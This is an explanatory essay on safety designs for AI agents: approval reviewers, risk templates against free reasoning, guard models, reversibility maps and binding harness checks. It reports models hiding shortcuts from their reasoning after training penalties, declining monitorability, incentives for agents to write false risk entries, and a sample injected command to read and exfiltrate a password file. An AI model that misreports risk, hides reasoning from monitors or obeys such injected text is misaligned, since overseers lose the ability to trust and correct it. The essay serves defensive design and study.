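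Codex can send requests for approval to a second agent instead of a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent sees the exact request, the user's messages, relevant tool calls and results, and the main agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer approves or denies the action and explains why. After a denial, the main agent must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. The software ends the turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

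The review can also include a risk level. Low- and medium-risk actions can proceed where the policy allows, high-risk ones also need enough authorisation from the user, and the policy denies critical ones. This resembles a risk template, except that the agent proposing the action doesn't fill it in. The review doesn't cover actions that the sandbox already permits.

OpenAI also lets users write rules that allow, forbid or require approval for commands that begin with certain words. These rules work like the analyst's list but take effect before the call. OpenAI's documentation recommends narrow rules such as `cargo test` over broad ones such as `python`, since a Python program can do almost anything.

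Codex can export structured events, though the export is off by default. A tool-decision event records whether a tool call was approved and whether the user or the configuration decided. With the export on, an analyst can count a month's denials without reading any prose, but would probably have to open the saved transcripts to learn why the agents requested the exceptions.

### Reasoning that nobody trained to look good

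Supporters of free deliberation have a strong argument that it gives reviewers better evidence. An agent fills in a template for a reader, and training shapes it to produce entries that readers accept, whereas it writes its thinking to work out what to do. If no part of training rewards the thinking for looking careful, the agent has less reason to leave out an embarrassing plan. A reviewer might find "the user said not to touch this, but it's the quickest way" in a thinking block but never in a form's "alternatives" field. A neatly completed form may also reassure a reviewer more than its contents justify.

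Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an unusually direct example of what happens when training does reach the written reasoning. In a small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the reasoning. Shortcuts are ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly. Open mentions of them fell by 61% during training, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

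Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes two further results from the report. Features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. An analyst who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

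*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the case as a reason for Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The case is only one small run, but it includes a comparison, which most evidence on this question lacks.

Even after the penalty, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so the reasoning was still worth reading. But the lack of a mention became weaker evidence that a run had no shortcut. Suppose 10% of runs contain a shortcut and runs without one never mention one. At the start of training, a run with no mention would have a 1.2% chance of containing a shortcut. At the end, the chance would be 3.9%, about three times as high. An admission in the reasoning would be good evidence of a problem at either point.

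Silence may become less reassuring for other reasons too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the study behind AISI's December post, reports that many properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, explains that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps and are better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to. Monitors that read only an agent's actions have also become easier to evade. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

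Models also differ in how well they control their reasoning, and may differ in how much of it they write down. Cheng writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant benchmark didn't exist. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays reports that OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets it do part of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. A reviewer can't read reasoning that the model never turns into words. Ri and colleagues' experiments suggest that even written reasoning may come after the model has largely made its decision.

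### Is training a template the same kind of pressure?

Developers who train an agent to write acceptable risk entries are shaping how it describes itself, and this may also change what it writes in its reasoning. In the toy experiments of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model for some property of its final output, such as admitting that it had cheated. The model also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning, although nobody had penalised the reasoning. Penalising what an agent writes in a risk field could likewise remove the evidence from both the field and the reasoning.

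The pressure doesn't require anyone to grade the entries. Suppose an agent in training earns one point for finishing a task, and a program blocks every call that the agent marks as irreversible. If the agent has no other way to finish, an honest entry earns nothing and a false one earns the point. Auditors catch a false entry with probability d and deduct k points, so the false entry earns 1 − dk on average. Honesty pays better only if

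dk > 1

If audits catch 5% of false entries, the penalty has to be more than 20 times the reward for the task to deter them. An audit based on a list of commands catches nearly all false entries about the listed commands and almost none about others, so the agent could learn to be truthful only about the commands that the auditors check.

A template is a report, and developers can train an agent to report accurately without training its thinking. Google's penalty discouraged admissions and could be avoided by saying nothing. A required field must be filled in, and if a program checks the entry against a backup system's records, a true entry gets a higher reward than a false one. A reward for correct format alone, like MOSAIC's, doesn't favour any particular content. Keeping both the template and the thinking also lets a reviewer compare them. If the field contains "reversible" but the thinking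 mentions that there is no backup, the contradiction is better evidence than either text alone.

The second answer is right about fields with checkable facts, such as who last read a directory. It is weaker for entries such as "potential harm", where a grader can judge little except how careful the text sounds. The safest training would reward an agent for true entries, never penalize it for admitting a risk, and hide its thinking from the grader. That reduces the direct pressure, but the toy experiments suggest that some pressure could still spread from the fields to the thinking.

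No published study appears to have measured this spread for risk fields. A study could adapt Google's comparison by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks, scoring the risk fields in only one of them, and counting how many unsafe actions each copy takes without mentioning the danger in its thinking.

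## Designs that combine the two

Many developers combine fields with free deliberation. They think prose is better for finding a hazard, because an agent can follow up whatever looks odd, and fields are better for reporting it, because a program can read them. Software can also look up some facts without asking the agent. The developers' designs differ in which text comes first, when the agent has to write it, and who fills in the fields.

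### Free reasoning first, fields second

In the simplest combination, the agent thinks in prose and then records its conclusions in fields, so the form doesn't constrain its reasoning. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy lost to formatting by separating the two in this way.

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group, uses this order in a guard model, a separate model that screens users' requests and an agent's responses. The guard writes a free-form analysis, then fills in one field with the kinds of risk it finds, or "No_Risk". In one example, a message tells an agent to ignore its instructions, read a password file and send the contents to an outside address. The guard discusses each part, then lists prompt injection, information theft and dangerous operations.

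On the team's own benchmark of requests, the largest version scored an F1 (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of 97.0%, against 84.8% for the best rival. Its lead was smaller on requests adapted from other groups' benchmarks, at 91.3% to 84.7%. The second test is fairer, because the team wrote the first benchmark as well as the risk categories and the training data.

Sceptics object that the fields, and even the analysis before them, may only justify a verdict the model has already reached. Some of the paper's results support this objection. The team trained small classifiers to read the guard's internal state after it had read a request but before it wrote anything. For the largest version of the guard, the classifiers achieved an F1 of 96.4% in about 50 milliseconds, while the written analysis took several seconds. Writing the analysis helped more with naming the kind of risk,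 raising the average F1 from 87.4% to 91.5%. But the classifiers read a model that had already learned to write such analyses, so their results don't show that the training in reasoning was unnecessary.

The training data raises a further doubt. A larger model labelled each example by reasoning at length, filling in a risk field, and then summarising its reasoning in a second field. The guard learned to write its analysis from these summaries, so the text it writes before its verdict imitates text that the larger model wrote after reaching one. The team discarded examples when models disagreed about the label, but the paper describes no similar check that the summaries were faithful.

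Reasoning before deciding may also be the wrong order for some hazards. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained six models to decide whether to refuse before they started thinking. Compliance with one set of harmful requests fell from 26–67% to 3–7% across the six models. Refusals of harmless requests rose in four models and fell in two. But these were chat requests, and an agent clearing a disk can't decide early about a hazard it hasn't discovered yet.

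This design gives a reviewer both a verdict that a program can sort and the reasoning behind it, but the agent has to write both. Coverage still depends on the prose, because a hazard the agent didn't notice will be missing from the fields too. Coupling improves only if something acts on the fields.

### A draft first, then a check

In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models first summarise the answer they would give, then analyse that summary against safety policies, and then either answer or refuse. The user sees only the final answer or refusal. The idea is that a purpose is easier to disguise in a request than in an answer. For example, a question about how counterfeit documents are made may sound like it is for police training, but a draft answer would show that it asks for the steps to make them.

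Cao and colleagues' dataset, ReSA, contains 80,426 examples. Most models refuse to draft harmful answers, so the team used an uncensored model for those drafts and another model for the safety analyses. They removed examples in which the verdict contradicted the analysis, such as those where the analysis found no policy violation but the verdict was "unsafe". A model trained on the remaining examples learns to make its verdict agree with its analysis, even when the analysis is wrong.

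Cao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, asked plainly and under seven kinds of attack. According to one automatic judge, their training raised the share of safe responses from 50% to 90%, compared with 78% when a separate guard model screened the untrained model's answers. The trained model also answered slightly more of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous, but its average on general tests fell by two points. Drafting itself may account for only a small part of the safety gain. On two attacks, their drafting method averaged 93%, and their own version of deliberative alignment, which reasons about policy without a draft, averaged 90%.

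Because of the extra text, the trained Qwen2.5-7B took 1.33 times as long as the untrained model on mathematics problems. It took about a quarter of the time on harmful requests, because it gave a short refusal where the untrained model often wrote at length.

None of these tests involved tool calls, but the procedure would be easy to apply to them. *ToolSafe* (2026) defines the equivalent task for agents as judging a proposed call before it runs, given the user's request, the history and, if available, the tool's description. The agent would write the exact command, and the harness would hold it while the agent filled in the fields for that command. The agent would then confirm the command, change it or drop it.

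Drafting the command first lets the agent fill in the risk fields for a specific command and path, rather than for a plan like "tidy up old exports". The harness can then confirm that the command it runs exactly matches the one the agent assessed. Abandoned drafts would also stay in the log, so an analyst could count how often the assessment changed what the agent did. If agents almost never revise a draft, even a dangerous one, the assessment probably has little effect.

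An important difference from chat is that a harmful answer contains the harm in its words, whereas a command to delete the export directory doesn't mention finance. Rereading the draft would reveal nothing wrong, so at least one field has to require the agent to look up information outside it. An agent may also be inclined to defend its own draft, which is a reason to run the check in a separate model call, as *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* does with its verifier.

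Cao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a version, rewarding it for writing a safe draft. In chat, this could teach a model to write a harmless summary and then a harmful answer, although their reward also scored the answer. An agent is less able to do this if its draft is the command that the harness will run.

### Templates only where the stakes are high

A trigger can reserve the template for the few risky calls, which saves effort and gives the agent less practice in writing "low risk".

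Some triggers are learned, such as the gate in Agarwal and colleagues' MOSAIC. *Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) trains a model to insert a structured check between its reasoning and its reply only when a request is risky or uncertain. It does this by leaving the check out of ordinary training examples. When Cao and colleagues added 1,000 ordinary examples without the draft and check, their Qwen model's time on the mathematics test fell from 77 seconds to 62, close to the untrained model's 58.

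Other triggers are fixed rules about tools. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes a filter that checks each call against rules in 0.1 milliseconds. Calls that pass go to a small model, which takes about 800 milliseconds, unless they use a tool on a safe list, such as one for reading files or searching the web.

A learned trigger tends to miss the calls where a template would help most. Suppose an agent makes 100 dangerous calls and notices the hazard in 60 of them unaided. If the trigger depends on the agent's own suspicion, the template opens for those 60 and for none of the other 40. A fixed rule that covers 90% of dangerous calls, whether or not the agent notices the hazard, would open it for about 36 of those 40.

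A fixed rule fails when the danger comes through a tool that the rule treats as safe. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead, instead of the user approving each one. Anthropic designed the classifier to catch dangerous actions the user didn't intend, such as an incident in Anthropic's log where an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote code branches. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode had a false-negative rate of 81% in a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous server-administration scenarios. Many risky changes went through file edits, which never reached the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a system that routes each tool call through the classifier, so that gap may have closed.

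Rules based on tool type are least useful for the shell, because that one tool can do almost anything. *CARE* (2026) therefore scores shell commands by their first word, from 0 for listing files to 1 for wiping a disk. An unknown command gets 0.35, less than a download, so a company's own `cleanup` script could get a fairly low score even if it deletes the exports. *ClawSentry* (2026) also looks at what a shell command contains and what effects it would have.

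False alarms matter less when they trigger the risk fields than when they block the action. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compared seven ways of judging risk on a benchmark of planted instructions. The three that missed about 5% of risky cases or fewer also flagged between 37 and 90% of harmless ones. Stopping that often would make an agent close to useless, but filling in four short fields would only slow it down.

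A trigger can also weigh the consequences of a mistake. *CASEL* (2026) multiplies the estimated probability that a call is wrong by the harm it would do. In its worked example, three calls are equally likely to be wrong, but one runs directly, one runs in a sandbox and one goes to a person for approval.

### Fields that software fills in

Some fields don't need the agent's opinion. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses software to decide whether an action is reversible. A person first writes a map of which tools undo which others. When the agent proposes a change, the software searches the map for a way back and scores it.

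| Relation in the map | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly undoes the action | Moving a file and moving it back | w |
| The action can be undone while some condition holds | Changing the bags on a booking that still exists | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool undoes it at a cost | Changing a flight and paying the fare difference to change back | w × (1 − loss) |
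| The action uses up something irreplaceable | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| The action reaches someone outside | Sending an email | 0 |

Here w is the mapmaker's confidence in the entry and is at most 1. A series of actions gets the lowest score among its steps, and the software blocks anything that scores below 0.80.

Suppose an agent wants to change a customer's flight and then email a travel certificate. If w is 0.95 and the loss is 0.10, the flight change scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 and would pass on its own. The email scores 0 because it can't be unsent. Together they score min(0.855, 0) = 0, so the software refuses the pair and gives the email as the reason.

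The obvious alternative is to ask a model. An appendix to the paper includes a prompt for a one-word answer, "REVERSIBLE" or "IRREVERSIBLE", but Kang and colleagues call it a legacy prompt and give no results for it. Their main comparison used a more elaborate critic, which normally makes two calls to GPT-4o-mini for each proposed change. The table shows task scores averaged across six agent models, where a score of 1 would mean completing every task.

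| Customer-service tasks | No check | Model as critic | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Retail | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Telecom | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

On airline tasks, POLAR did better than the critic with all six models. Compared with no check, it helped the four weaker models and hurt the two strongest. In retail, it often blocked returns and exchanges because they affect the outside world, although customers may well have asked for them.

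The airline result doesn't show that the map was useful, either. In a separate test with one small model, Kang and colleagues reduced the map to exact inverses. The airline map has none, so the software blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full map. Blocking a weak agent's changes apparently helped whether or not the software had information about them. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than harm prevented.

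The design makes refusals easier to audit, since each one can be traced to an entry in the map. It adds no model calls, and an agent can't get past it by writing "reversible". However, people have to write the map, and they disagree about what belongs in it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility. Their classes differed from those derived from the tool makers' own labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original classes. One suggestion rated a browser search tool as having no effect, although the tool has an option to write the results to a file.

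Undoing an agent's change can also do harm. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happened when a colleague edited a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the agent's saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. Merging the changes instead kept the colleague's work every time, but in the four cases where both edits touched the same line, it left the agent's mistake in place for someone else to resolve.

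### Fields that bind

A risk field is binding when the harness refuses to run a call that contradicts it. If the agent writes "irreversible" and the policy requires approval for irreversible actions, the harness holds the call until it is approved. The agent therefore can't enter a warning in the field and then ignore it. An auditor also knows that no call in the log ran in conflict with the agent's entry for it.

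The text and the action can be made to agree in two ways. An agent can write "irreversible" and drop the deletion, or write "reversible" and go ahead with it. The harness accepts both, so binding guarantees that the text matches the action but not that the text is true.

Training can push an agent towards the false entry. In the earlier audit example, a false entry stopped paying once dk, the chance that auditors catch it times the penalty, exceeded the one point for finishing the task. If reviewers approve an honest request with probability a, honesty pays better when

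dk > 1 − a

If audits catch 5% of false entries and reviewers approve 80% of requests, the penalty has to exceed only 4 points to deter lying, compared with 20 if reviewers approve none. According to Machine Heart, Anthropic has found that users approve about 93% of permission requests, which would lower the threshold to 1.4. But reviewers ought to refuse the most dangerous calls, so the approval rate for those falls to roughly 0 and the threshold returns to about 20. The agent therefore has the most to gain from lying about the calls where an honest entry matters most, unless it has a safe way to finish the task.

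The remedy is to base the judgment on evidence instead of the agent's word. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, a risky edit to a private file can count as restorable only after the harness confirms that it has saved a copy. When they made saving fail, the harness treated the edit as "irreversible" and withheld it in every test. A saved copy makes the file restorable, but someone may still need the original before it is restored.

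### The export directory again

The table applies each design to the disk-clearing task, where the agent is about to delete the export directory that finance still reads.

| Design | What happens to the delete command | Does the agent learn that finance depends on the files? |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, then fields | It runs unless the agent notices a problem | Only if the agent looks up who reads them |
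| Draft, then check | The agent examines the exact path first | Only if the check asks who reads them |
| Template with a learned trigger | It probably runs, because the directory looks unused | Probably not |
| Template with a rule for deletions | The agent has to fill in the template first | Only if a field asks who reads them |
| Reversibility filled in by software | The software blocks it, because no backup exists | No |
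| Binding verdict | The harness blocks it if the agent writes "irreversible" | No |

A guard like Ant Group's might also stop the deletion, because its list of dangerous responses includes a nearly identical command, `rm -rf /var/log/*` "to clean disk space". But the guard reads one message at a time, so it couldn't connect the deletion with the access times in an earlier tool result. It might equally flag the harmless step of clearing the package cache.

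Software that checks only reversibility stops the deletion for the wrong reason. If the agent moved the exports to archive storage instead, it could move them back, so the action would get a perfect score on a map like POLAR's. Finance's script would still fail at the start of the month because the files wouldn't be where it looks for them.

Of these designs, only those that make someone look up the directory's readers would reliably reveal the dependence. Software could also do this by filling in "last read by" from the access records before the agent starts its assessment. The agent would then reason freely about what Monday's read means, since it could have come from a monthly report or a virus scanner. Where a server doesn't keep reliable access times, the field should contain "unknown", because "nobody" could lead the agent to delete the directory.

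The harness could check the same fact and refuse to delete or move any directory that another team's account has read in the past 60 days, unless that team agrees. This would stop both the deletion and the move to archive storage, whatever the agent wrote. It would still miss a directory that another team's script reads once a year, if the script last ran more than 60 days ago.
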